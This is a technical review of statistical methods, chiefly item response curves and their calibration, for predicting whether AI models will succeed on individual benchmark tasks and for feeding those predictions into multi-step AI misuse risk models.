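The figures for new pairings are near-perfect, but the method can't handle a language model or scaffold that is missing from the fit. For a new pairing of known parts, it gives testing a head start. Before the agent attempted any task, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average, and matching that accuracy with randomly chosen tasks took about ten attempts. The advantage was gone by about 40 tasks. An error of 0.79 can still turn a 50% chance of success into a predicted 69%.

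*Agent psychometrics* reports only AUC, which doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are well calibrated. This gap is a particular problem for an entirely new benchmark, where the regression could underestimate every task's difficulty by two logits and predict an 88% chance of success when the true chance is 50%.

### A separate predictor for each model

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, report calibration as well as ranking. They use GPT-4o to rate what each item demands instead of fitting item curves. The ratings run from 0 to "5+" on 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning, fields of knowledge, and incidental features such as length. A question about someone's false belief might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures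 how hard the answer is to guess.

The levels refer to people. Roughly, an item is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would very probably include someone who could solve it, and each further level makes the group ten times larger. Adding stronger AI models to the data therefore doesn't change an item's level, but it can change the item's fitted difficulty, which depends on the source models.

The closest psychometric method is the linear logistic test model, which Fischer introduced in 1973. It models an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of the item's demands and gives each test-taker a single ability, much as *Agent psychometrics* does with its ratings. Zhou and colleagues replace the single ability with a separate random forest for each of 15 language models, trained on that model's own passes and failures with the 19 numbers as input. One model can therefore be weak at knowledge and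 strong at logic without affecting the forecasts for another.

The data cover 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The table compares the forest with two other predictors, one using text embeddings and one using a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question. Each cell gives the AUC and then the ECE, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

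| Left out of training | Rated demands | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.12 |

All three predictors rank random items well, but the demand ratings are much more accurate on unfamiliar material. Embeddings do no better than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because they capture the topic and wording of the training benchmarks, which are poor guides to difficulty elsewhere.

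These figures aren't directly comparable with those of *Agent psychometrics*. A "new task" in Zhou and colleagues' study is a whole type of question, while in *Agent psychometrics* it is another item from a familiar benchmark. Zhou and colleagues also compute AUC separately for each model, so predicting the model's average success rate for every task scores 0.5, not 0.72. Their 0.81 is therefore stronger than it seems beside the 0.84 for SWE-bench Verified, although most of their items are short questions rather than agent tasks.

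The drop on new benchmarks varied by model. AUC fell from 0.88 on random items to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard items. The best models succeeded fairly often even at the top demand level, so the predictor had few of their failures to learn from.

### How calibration can be good and ranking weak

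On new benchmarks, predictions for GPT-4o had the highest AUC of the 15 models but also the highest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.058. Predictions for o1 had an ECE of only 0.015, nearly the lowest, even though their AUC was much lower.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still have a low AUC. Suppose a model solves 84% of tasks, as o1 did. One set of features sorts the tasks into two equal groups with success rates of 0.90 and 0.78, and a more informative set sorts them into equal groups with rates of 0.98 and 0.70. If the forecasts match these rates, both sets give an ECE of zero, but the AUC is 0.61 with the first and 0.76 with the second. When features reveal little about difficulty, a calibrated predictor's forecasts stay close to the average success rate, which lowers its AUC without raising its ECE.

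In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that illustrates this. They gave the forest only three of the 19 numbers: how unusual the item is, how long it would take, and how hard it is to guess. On random items, the ECE improved slightly, from 0.011 to 0.006, while the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Forecasts near the average are calibrated only while the average stays the same, and on new benchmarks the three-number forest had an ECE of 0.089, more than twice that of the full one.

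The supplement also has an example of the reverse, with fair ranking and poor calibration. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that needs no training beyond a model's estimated abilities. If a_i is the model's ability on demand i, d_i is the level that the item requires, and g is a number from 0 to 1 for how easy the answer is to guess, the forecast is

P = [(Σ σ(a_i − d_i)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1, the formula gives a plain average. Smaller values of r give more influence to the demands the model is least able to meet. The best version, with r = 0.25, had an AUC of 0.76 but an ECE of 0.11. One level on a rubric needn't correspond to one logit, and the formula doesn't correct for that. The random forest doesn't have this problem because it learns its probabilities from actual passes and failures.

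The low ECE of 0.04 on new benchmarks may understate the error on any single one. If it pools all the hidden benchmarks, errors on some may cancel errors on others.

### Allowing for an uncertain difficulty

A difficulty predicted from a task's content is much less certain than one fitted to a hundred responses, and the forecast should account for the extra uncertainty. If the difficulties in a benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 logits and the regression explains 44% of their variance, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.56, or about 1.5 logits.

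Take a model whose ability is two logits above a new task's predicted difficulty. The plain curve gives it a chance of σ(2), or 0.88. With a standard error of 1.5, the averaging formula from the start of the report gives

P ≈ σ(2 / √(1 + π × 1.5² / 8)) = σ(1.46) ≈ 0.81

The chance of failure rises from 12% to 19%. If the model's ability also has a standard error of 0.6, the combined standard error is √(1.5² + 0.6²), or about 1.6, and the chance of success falls from 81% to 80%. Uncertainty about the task matters far more in this case than uncertainty about the model.

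*Agent psychometrics* puts the predicted difficulty into the curve without this correction, so its probabilities are probably too extreme. AUC can't detect the problem because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, which the correction doesn't change when every task has the same standard error. Truong and colleagues estimate the weights and abilities together, which may partly avoid the overconfidence because fitting to the responses themselves penalizes probabilities that are too extreme.

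The analyst should estimate the standard error by comparing the predicted and fitted difficulties of tasks left out of the regression. If the new task belongs to a new benchmark, the analyst should leave out whole benchmarks, since leaving out random tasks would make the error look too small.

Averaging gives a reasonable probability for one task, but the errors on many tasks may not be independent. Suppose the predicted difficulty of each of 100 new tasks is two logits below a model's ability. If the errors in difficulty are independent, the model should solve about 81 tasks, give or take 4. If the regression's predictions are all off by the same amount, the expected number is still about 81, but the model would solve about 62 if the tasks are 1.5 logits harder than predicted and about 97 if they are 1.5 logits easier.

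### A new task and a stronger model

None of these three studies tested predictions of how models stronger than those in the fit would do on tasks no model had attempted. Truong and colleagues came closest by holding out models and questions together, but they didn't choose the held-out models for being stronger. In *Agent psychometrics*, every language model in the tests also appears in the fit, even when a whole benchmark is new. Zhou and colleagues train each predictor on thousands of the target model's own results, so they can't forecast a new model's performance until they have collected those results. They also tried one forest for all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra input. It did about as well as the separate forests, but the name is no help in predicting the results of a model that wasn't in the training data.

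Predicting a new model's success on an untried task is probably harder than predicting for a new model or an untried task alone, because the regression learns from difficulties estimated from weaker models' results. Suppose all 40 source models failed two tasks, one slightly beyond them and the other far beyond. Item fitting gives both tasks the same difficulty, which depends largely on the prior. The regression then gives no weight to the differences between the two tasks, although those differences may determine which one a stronger model can solve.

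Human-based demand levels avoid that problem, since they don't depend on which models failed. But the scales stop at "5+", and few items in the data are that demanding. A random forest can't extend a trend beyond its training data, because it averages the outcomes of training items. Even if ten or a hundred times fewer people could do a task than could do any level 5 item, the forest would give it the same forecast as the hardest training items.

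## Correcting, reporting and using the predictions

An analyst with one new model can't refit every item curve, because each item would have only one new result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their item parameters will need refitting and validation for future models. In the meantime, a few dozen results from the new model are enough to check the old curves and correct some of their errors. The table lists the steps in order.

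| Step | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run a small random sample of items, plus any items chosen for information | A poor estimate of ability | Faulty item curves |
| 2. Compare predicted and observed success by difficulty band | Nothing, but it shows which correction to try | All errors |
| 3. Refit the intercept and, with enough evidence, the slope | Predictions that are too high or too low overall (intercept), or too extreme or too cautious (slope) | A changed order of difficulty |
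| 4. Average over uncertainty in ability and difficulty | Overconfidence from estimation error | Curves of the wrong shape |
| 5. Add harder items and link them to the old scale | A shortage of informative items for a strong model | A changed order of difficulty |

If the check still fails after these steps, or if the items are saturated, the analyst should report the model's results on the items it attempted and make no item-level predictions.

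### Why the sample should be random

The items that an adaptive test chooses provide little evidence of how well the curves predict the rest of the benchmark, so the analyst also needs a random sample of the whole benchmark. The analyst should estimate ability from the chosen items and predict the results on the random ones before looking at them. Fifty random items also give a success rate with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points, even if the curves are wrong.

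If hard items are rare, a random sample may contain only a few. It is then better to draw a set number at random from each difficulty band, and to weight each band by its share of the benchmark when estimating the total score.

An adaptive test can miss that a new model's ability lies outside the range of the source models. When Wang and colleagues measured how well models resist pressure to change a correct answer, their source models had abilities from −2.44 to 2.18. The adaptive test put Phi-4-reasoning-plus inside that range, at 1.78, but the full set of 416 items put it well outside, at 3.13. An analyst who relied on the adaptive estimate would not have realized that predictions for this model were extrapolations.

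### Refitting the intercept and slope

Medical researchers often have to adapt a risk model to a new hospital or country. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, recommends measuring how well the old model performs on the new patients before changing it. It also makes sense to measure how well item response curves predict a new AI model's success before correcting the predictions, because a correction can hide the fault that made it necessary.

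The correction uses the same line as the calibration intercept and slope:

logit(p_new) = α + β logit(p_old)

The analyst fits a logistic regression to the target model's passes and failures, with the log-odds of the old prediction as the only variable. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, explains that changing only the intercept, α, is appropriate when the outcome is more or less common than in the original data. Changing the slope, β, as well is appropriate when the prediction model is overfitted and its variables have the right relative effects but the wrong overall strength.

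Suppose the curves' predictions for 50 random items are 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They imply 34.5 successes, but the model solves only 26.

| Predicted chance | Items | Solved | Observed rate | Intercept refitted | Intercept and slope refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 | 15 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

With the slope β fixed at 1, the best α is −0.92. Fitting both gives an α of −0.62 and a β of 0.70. The second fit is closer to the observed rates, as it must be with an extra parameter, but β has a standard error of 0.29. The data are compatible with any slope from about 0.1 to 1.3, so they don't show that the curves are too steep.

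*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure for choosing between the versions. The first step compares the original predictions with the most flexible correction. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which is 9.0 in this example. This is above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two parameters, so some correction is justified. Freeing the slope as well as the intercept adds only 1.0 to the statistic, below the threshold of 3.84 for one parameter, so under this procedure the analyst would change only the intercept.

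The medical procedure can also re-estimate the effect of every variable. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, which applies it to heart-valve patients, notes that the procedure does this only when there is enough evidence that the effects have changed. The equivalent for item curves would be to re-estimate the difficulty of every item, which can't be done from one model's results.

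Under the Rasch curve, adding −0.92 to the log-odds is the same as lowering the model's ability by 0.92. An intercept correction is therefore a new ability estimate from the random items. It helps when the first estimate came from unrepresentative items, another benchmark or a trend. If the first estimate came from the same 50 items, α would be exactly zero and the analyst would learn nothing about the overall level from the check. Under the 2PL, shifting the log-odds is not the same as changing the ability, because a change in ability has more effect on steep items.

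As long as β is positive, neither correction changes the order of the items' predictions, so the AUC stays the same. If quite different items are hard for the target model, β falls towards zero and every prediction is close to the model's average success rate, so the predictions don't show which tasks it will solve.

### Easy items say little about hard ones

A much harder item from the same benchmark has predicted log-odds of −3, or a 4.7% chance of success. Correcting only the intercept lowers this to 1.9%, while refitting the slope as well raises it to 6.2%. The 50 responses give little basis for choosing between the two corrections, so it remains unclear whether the original prediction for this item was too high or too low.

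The uncertainty of the two-parameter correction shows the problem more directly. If L is the old log-odds, the standard error of the corrected log-odds is

√(var(α) + L² var(β) + 2L cov(α, β))

In the example, this is 0.30 for an item at L = 1, near the middle of the sample, and 1.19 for an item at L = −3. The 95% interval for the chance of success on the item at L = −3 runs from 0.6% to 40%. Even this interval assumes that the straight line continues beyond the range of predictions in the sample, which the 50 responses can't confirm. A correction fitted only on items that the model nearly always solves would be even worse, and the only remedy is to run the model on some hard items.

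### Averaging after the correction

The corrected predictions still need the averaging described at the start of the report. After an intercept correction under the Rasch curve, the standard error of α replaces that of the ability estimate, and the analyst combines it with the standard error of the item's difficulty. In the example, α has a standard error of 0.32. If an item has a corrected chance of success of 0.78 and its difficulty has a standard error of 0.5, averaging lowers the prediction only to 0.77. If the difficulty were estimated from the task's text and had a standard error of 1.5, the prediction would fall to 0.71.

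The fitting software may report standard errors that are too small. Wang and colleagues refitted their curves nine times, leaving out one source model each time. Half the difficulties moved by more than about 0.1 logits, and one in twenty moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52, depending on the category. The typical shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as sampling noise alone would produce. Refitting this way takes little computation and gives a more realistic standard error.

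A refitted slope below 1 already compensates on average for errors in item difficulty, so also averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty could correct for them twice. An analyst who refits the slope should therefore average only over the uncertainty in α and β, unless an item's difficulty is much less certain than the difficulties in the sample.

### Adding harder items

When a model solves nearly every item, measuring its ability requires harder items on the same scale as the old ones. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that when a benchmark's items change, ability estimates from different periods aren't directly comparable unless the old and new items share a scale.

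One way to make the link is to include some old items in the new test. The analyst fits the new test separately and looks for the constants that bring the shared items back to their old difficulties:

b_old = A × b_new + B

Under the Rasch curve, A is 1 and B is the shared items' average difficulty on the old scale minus their average on the new one. If those averages are 0.4 and −0.8, B is 1.2, and a new item with a difficulty of 2.0 moves to 3.2 on the old scale.

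The link is uncertain, so *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) draws many plausible sets of item parameters. It calculates A and B separately for each set and applies them to every item in that set. The final difficulties therefore include the uncertainty in the link. Shared items with more responses get more weight.

Shared models can also provide the link. Li and colleagues fit their items in subsets and rely on every model attempting every item, which is seldom feasible with human test-takers. This works for new AI tasks only if the old source models are still available to run, and those models may be too weak to solve any of the new items.

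Wang and colleagues address this problem by giving the source models many attempts. When a target model falls outside the fitted range, their search method finds new items near its ability. The source models attempt each new item 40 times, and the analyst fits the item difficulties while holding the source models' abilities fixed. If the strongest source model has an ability of 1.05, it should solve an item of difficulty 3.3 about four times in 40 attempts. A single attempt would very likely fail and provide little information about the item's difficulty. But the fitted difficulties depend on the lower end of the curve, where the predictions of different curve shapes differ most.

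The extra items can change an ability estimate substantially. On refusing harmful requests, the adaptive test put Falcon-H1R-7B's ability at 4.91, compared with 1.05 for the strongest source model. Adding 47 new items to the adaptive test's items lowered the estimate to 3.12. The full set of old items gave 3.60, and adding the new items to that set lowered it to 3.28. The two final estimates still differ by 0.16, several times their reported standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05, which are calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly.

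Predictions for the generated items were less accurate. When Wang and colleagues used the source models as targets, predicted and observed success rates on these items typically differed by about 0.2, whereas chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.08. The search also selects items partly because the target happened to pass half its attempts at them, so a fair check requires new attempts at the same items.

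### When to stop predicting

Evaluators should stop predicting single items if a band's predicted success rate remains far from its observed rate after correction, or if the model solves a harder band more often than an easier one by more than chance would explain. They should also stop, though the evidence is less clear, if residuals are large and consistent on one type of task, because this suggests that the order of difficulty has changed.

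When this happens, the analyst can still report the result from the random sample, which in the example is 26 of 50 items solved, or 52%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 66%. AIPW, which needs a random sample, may narrow the interval for the total score. BenchPress can predict total scores on other benchmarks, but neither method gives the probability that the model will solve a particular task.

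If the model solves all 50 items, we can report directly that its failure rate on the benchmark is probably below about 6%. The item curves aren't useful for identifying which items it would still fail. Judges who compare transcripts may still distinguish between two such models, but their comparisons don't provide item probabilities either. When one task matters a great deal and is safe to run, repeated attempts at it are better evidence of whether the model will succeed than any curve.

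### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge an item-level prediction:

- the source models, their release dates, the range of their abilities, and how many are versions of the same model
- the target model's estimated ability with its standard error, and how far it lies inside or outside that range
- the split used to test the method, such as random models, later models or the strongest models
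- predicted and observed success in each difficulty band, with the number of items, before and after any correction
- the values of α and β, and which items the analyst used to fit them
- the share of items that every source model solved, and the share that none did
- whether a prediction is for one attempt or for success over several.

The shares of items solved by all source models and by none are easy to calculate and probably the most neglected. The share that no source model solved shows how many predictions depend mainly on the prior.

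*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive security work by AI agents, reports uncertainty about the top of the scale well. It fits Rasch curves to 250 tasks, which each agent attempted four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lowest. The curves place 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning it has less than an even chance of success on each. Refits on resampled data put that number between 48 and 78. This interval describes agents already in the fit, so it would be too narrow for a new agent.

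### An error in ability grows when steps multiply

Predictions of task success are also used to estimate risk. Suppose a harmful project has three steps, an AI agent must succeed at all of them, and its estimated chance of success at each is 0.5. If success at each step follows a Rasch curve and the outcomes are independent given ability, the results depend on the agent's true ability as follows.

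| True ability | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| One logit higher | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| One logit lower | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Equally likely to be one logit higher or lower | 0.50 on average | 0.21 on average |

In the last row, each step's forecast is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the three forecasts gives 0.125 instead of the correct 0.21. Success at the first step is evidence of high ability, so it raises the chance of success at the second from 0.5 to 0.61, and success at both raises the chance at the third to 0.68. The correct probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.61 × 0.68, or about 0.21.

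For three steps at even odds, with errors equally likely in either direction, the average is exactly

0.125 + 1.5 × (variance of the step probability)

The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten steps, multiplying the averages gives about 0.1%, while averaging over the two possible abilities gives 2.2%.

Only errors that the steps share have this effect. If the analyst knew the ability exactly and the errors in the three difficulties were independent, 0.125 would be correct. A simulation should therefore draw the ability once per run and use it for every step, but draw each step's difficulty separately. If all the difficulties came from one regression on task descriptions, they also share part of their error, and the simulation should draw that part once per run too.

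When steps are alternatives, assuming independence instead overstates the chance of success. If two routes each have a 0.5 chance of success, independence implies a 0.75 chance that at least one succeeds. The shared uncertainty about ability lowers this to 0.70, because an agent that fails at one route is more likely to fail at the other.

### How published risk models treat this

Several risk models use benchmark results to estimate the probability of each step, mostly through expert judgment rather than item response curves. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early example, suggests that evaluations closely matched to each real step could reduce the need for experts.

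*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks by people using AI. Each model splits an attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through a network. For one ransomware model, nine human experts estimated an attacker's chance of success at each step, given the hardest benchmark task that the AI could solve. Language models playing the role of experts made the estimates for the other eight.

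Each expert gave a best guess and a range, and a simulation sampled from those ranges. Each run took all its estimates from one expert, so it captured one kind of shared error, where an expert is too optimistic about every step in the chain. The method could also treat the AI's benchmark level as uncertain, but the two main scenarios fix it, one at the best level at the time and the other at a level high enough to solve the benchmark. The results therefore leave out the error in ability that produced the 0.21 above.

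Murray and colleagues also need to rank benchmark tasks from easiest to hardest, though they acknowledge that AI models don't pass tasks in that order. For BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities, they add up the ranks of the tasks a model solved. If a model solved the tasks ranked 1, 3 and 14, the sum would be 18. Ranks 1 to 5 add up to 15 and ranks 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the method would treat the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 5. This gives a usable level, but it discards the evidence that the order of difficulty is different for the model.

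In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also multiply the probabilities of an attack's phases. They define each probability as conditional on success in the earlier phases, which would make the product exact if the numbers reflected that condition. For cyberattacks, however, they say they neglect correlation between phases, and they report single values without carrying uncertainty through the calculation. For biological weapons, they set the probabilities separately for each level of attacker skill, which partly accounts for the same skill affecting success in more than one phase.

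For their main cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues use the share of runs in which an AI agent completed a whole 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which avoids the multiplication. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Measuring whole runs accounts for any dependence between the steps, but ten runs give imprecise estimates, with exact 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.56 for two successes and 0.26 to 0.88 for six. The rates also depend on the computing budget, since success was still rising at the largest budget tested.

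In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that most current risk models assume independent parameters. They consider this rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to rise together. They say modelers assume independence because even ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and there is little data to estimate them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists tools for modeling dependence, including Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on each other, and copulas, which join separate probability distributions into one.

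Where the steps resemble benchmark tasks, item curves reduce the work by replacing the 45 correlations with one uncertain ability shared by all the steps. This is a simplification, since an agent may be good at writing malware and bad at avoiding detection, and the attacker's own skill also matters. It is still likely to be closer to the truth than assuming the steps are independent.
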